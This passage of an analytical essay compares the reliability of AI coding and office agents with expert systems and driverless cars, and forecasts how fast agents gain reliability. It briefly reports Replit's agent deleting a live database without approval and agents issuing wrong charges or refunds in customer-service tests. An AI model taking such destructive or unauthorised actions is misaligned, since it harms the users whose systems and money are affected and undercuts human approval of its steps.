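| Trials are cheap and fast | Yes | No | Partly |
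| Someone has measured the remaining obstacles | Partly | No | No |
| Money and inputs are growing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing methods look sufficient | Yes | Partly | Unknown |
| Upkeep is light | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Buyers, regulators and infrastructure are ready | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Total** | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Coding with automatic tests most resembles R1. In both, a skilled person who used to do the whole job checks the output, and most mistakes are caught before they reach a customer. Coding also meets Karpathy's three conditions for practice almost perfectly, because a computer can restore a project to its starting state, let the agent try again thousands of times and run the tests after each attempt. The two differ in upkeep. McDermott's team wrote R1's rules by hand for one company's products, and DEC then needed a permanent staff to keep them accurate. A coding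 agent learns from a huge range of projects, and its maker improves it for all customers at once. But the code that agents write also needs maintenance, and faults that make it hard to maintain can pass every automatic test.

AI agents doing office work that a person checks look more like the commercial expert systems of the 1980s, which often worked when companies first installed them. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed fix the order of an agent's steps in advance, and somebody has to change that order when an insurer changes its forms. Agents also cannot practice this work by trial and error, because a company cannot send the same claim to an insurer a thousand times to see which wording works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, reviewed failed attempts by older models and found that agents struggled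 where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information. Much office work has these features, though newer models may cope better. Agents differ most from expert systems when staff leave. A firm that lost its only knowledge engineer in 1989 could no longer change its system, whereas today another employee can usually rewrite an agent's instructions in plain English.

Driverless cars are the nearest precedent for agents that take hard-to-reverse actions without supervision, such as deleting records or sending money abroad. Both must handle rare cases themselves or detect that they can't, in which case they can usually stop and wait for help. Patel, Karpathy's interviewer, pointed out that agents have the advantage that another copy needs computing power but no new vehicle.

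Muse does not fit neatly into any column. It spends its users' money, but most shopping is easier to undo than it seems because a buyer can usually return a wrong pair of shoes. The column for hard-to-undo actions so covers fewer everyday actions than its name suggests.

### Does driving tell us anything about software?

Christiano and Karpathy draw opposite lessons from self-driving cars. After losing his bets, Christiano warned against concluding that unreliability will hold back AI in general. He argued that driving depends unusually on vigilance, even for people, because most minutes are easy but a driver must not make a mistake in the rare dangerous one. Programmers can write tests and think carefully about their code, so they don't have to make a long series of snap judgments without checking any of them. When exceptional moments matter in such work, he thought, they are more often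 opportunities than dangers.

Karpathy took nearly the opposite view in his October 2025 conversation with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that the gap between a demonstration and a product is largest where failure would do too much harm, as in production software. This does not apply to "vibe coding", in which people describe a program to an AI and accept what it writes, usually for something unimportant. In serious software, one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he said it is "almost unbounded how terrible something could be".

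Patel raised the common objection that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, and a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. But he noted that agents produce code constantly, so they would get through seven years' worth in far less time. Karpathy added that software is in some ways a much harder problem, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do. Patel suggested that much of the work on cars had gone into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply. Karpathy was not sure how much they supply, but he granted that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". He still expected software to have its own equivalents of remote operators and of protesters who put traffic cones on Waymos.

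Christiano and Karpathy are partly answering different questions. Christiano asks whether somebody can check the work before it matters, while Karpathy asks what happens when a mistake gets past the check.

Adoption so far favours Christiano. Coding agents spread despite a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in a driverless car. Within weeks of his interview, Karpathy himself went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Coding agents can probably spread while still unreliable because programmers review the output before it takes effect and make up for the agent's errors, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains.

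Such a check can make an agent's accepted changes more reliable without any improvement in the model. If the agent gets 99% of its changes right, and the tests and the reviewer together catch nine out of ten mistakes, about 99.9% of the changes that pass are right.

Automatic tests alone catch less than Christiano's description suggests, though. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Karpathy also still holds programmers who use agents to the professional standard, telling them in an April 2026 talk, "You're still responsible for your software just as before" (quoted in Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*).

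The evidence on unattended work supports Karpathy more. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group that proposed twelve measures of reliability, have extended their tests to 15 models released up to mid-2026. They ran each task five times. One of their measures gives an agent a perfect score if it always succeeds or always fails on a task, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, because a user cannot tell which attempt will fail. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on general tasks such as web research. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

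Recent models were better at judging how likely they were to be right, and the strongest ones broke fewer rules and rarely committed serious violations. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The evidence is limited because the group used one setup for each of two sets of tasks, the customer service set had only 26 tasks after they removed those with errors, and another language model judged the violations.

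The few public disasters also support Karpathy. Replit's agent deleted a live database, the kind of software failure he described, because it could act on a real system without anyone approving the step. On balance, Christiano seems right about writing code and Karpathy about letting agents act on systems that are already running. The boundary between the two is moving, however, because experienced users of Claude Code often let it work without approving each action, which makes software work a little more like driving.

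### How fast do agents gain nines?

Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work can be compared with METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, with the 50% time horizon as the half-life. On this model, the tasks an agent can do 99.9% of the time are a tenth as long as those it can do 99% of the time. If horizons double every seven months, a tenfold gain takes about two years, so each nine takes the same two years. At the faster recent pace of 131 days per doubling, each nine takes about 14 months.

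The model probably overstates agents' reliability on short tasks. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. The curve through METR's estimates for spring 2026 shows the same pattern, and on it each nine of reliability beyond 99% shortens the task agents can complete about 32-fold. Task length would have to double five times to make up for that, which would take about 21 months at the recent pace. Karpathy's team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. If the trend holds, agents are gaining nines on METR's tasks about as fast as Tesla's cars did.

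Under the two models, AI agents would reach 99.9% success on tasks that take a person one hour sometime between spring 2028 and spring 2030. This forecast is itself a clear-path argument, and it depends on a trend holding at reliability levels that nobody has measured. METR expects the trend to hold there, and its original paper reported almost the same doubling time at 80% success as at 50%.

One reason to expect slower progress is that real systems make some random errors however short the task, whereas a curve fitted around 50% success assumes that the error rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter (Hamilton 2026). If an agent fails at one task in 200 for reasons unrelated to length, longer horizons alone will never take it to 99.9% reliability.

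*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from the curve whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. The curve mixes hard and easy tasks, and agents fail early on the hard ones, so the average failure rate can fall even if the rate rises within every task. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was in METR's spring estimates, the data are consistent with either a rising or a falling failure rate within tasks. Running the same task several times helps distinguish the two, but only if the first ten minutes of a long task are as easy as a ten-minute task.

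Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two openly available models. Every time, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists the models had to read. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect in real work is unknown. But the results suggest that an agent's record on short jobs overstates how well it will do the same steps in a long one.

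### Different views of history

Some of this dispute may be about history more than about agents. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) study the argument over whether artificial general intelligence will transform society. They conclude that the disagreement depends on beliefs about how technology changes, which technical facts cannot settle. "Transformationalists", who expect a profound change, and sceptics disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and whether innovation will speed up, continue at the same pace or stagnate.

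Their clearest example is a long dispute between Kurzweil, the futurist who expected people to be dictating most text by 2009, and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used. Kurzweil sees exponential growth where Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, and the two curves look alike until growth slows. Modis's method has also led to a wrong forecast. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

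Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on transformationalists, though they say that sceptics also rely on beliefs about history. Their conclusion only partly applies to whether a coding agent needs another nine of reliability, which is a much narrower question. People choose whether to treat driving as the right precedent for software, and their personal history plausibly affects that choice. Karpathy says he gets many of his intuitions from five years at Tesla, whereas Christiano had spent 10 to 20 hours studying cars and thousands on AI. But people can count how often agents break live systems and how often reviewers reject the agents' work, so the two men could find out who is right on those points without sharing a view of history.

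### Few cases, and a fairer test

Eight cases cannot support much of a theory, and they are not fully independent, since R1 and MYCIN share a technology and the Falcon 9 booster and Starship share a company. R1, the booster, solar panels and dictation all get a yes for low-stakes errors, partial products and fast trials, and no other case gets all three. These features also affect each other. Low-stakes errors make trials easier to run, and a product that people can use early provides more trials, so we can't tell from the table which of the three mattered.

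Hindsight is a worse problem. Anyone choosing features today knows which technologies succeeded and will tend to think of features that fit. Five of the eight have reached routine use in some form. A meaningless feature that applied to four of the eight would have a one in 14 chance of applying only to technologies that did. Someone who considered a few dozen features would probably find several that fit by luck. Hindsight can also bias the marks, since it is easy to remember fusion's errors as expensive and a booster's as cheap when one knows which succeeded.

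A fairer test would begin with a list made before the outcomes were clear, such as *Technology Review*'s breakthroughs of 2001 to 2005. Researchers would write the rules for marking each feature in advance. Two people would then mark every technology separately, reading only documents from before the date of the claim. Another team would use sales and operating records to determine which technologies had arrived. The researchers would drop features on which the two markers often disagreed. The markers should not recognise the technologies, which rules out famous ones like fusion. It also rules out using a language model to mark old cases, since it may have learned the outcomes in training.

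If 60% of technologies whose errors have minor consequences arrived and 40% of the others did, the test would need about 190 technologies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 33 checkable entries from *Technology Review* would be far too few. The collection of 1,055 forecasts that the US Defense Department paid for might be large enough, if its documents describe the technologies in enough detail.

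We can mark agents on these features now, before anybody knows the result. The marks above imply that companies will stop reading every line of well-tested code long before they let an agent send large payments unsupervised. If companies allow those payments first, these are probably the wrong features.
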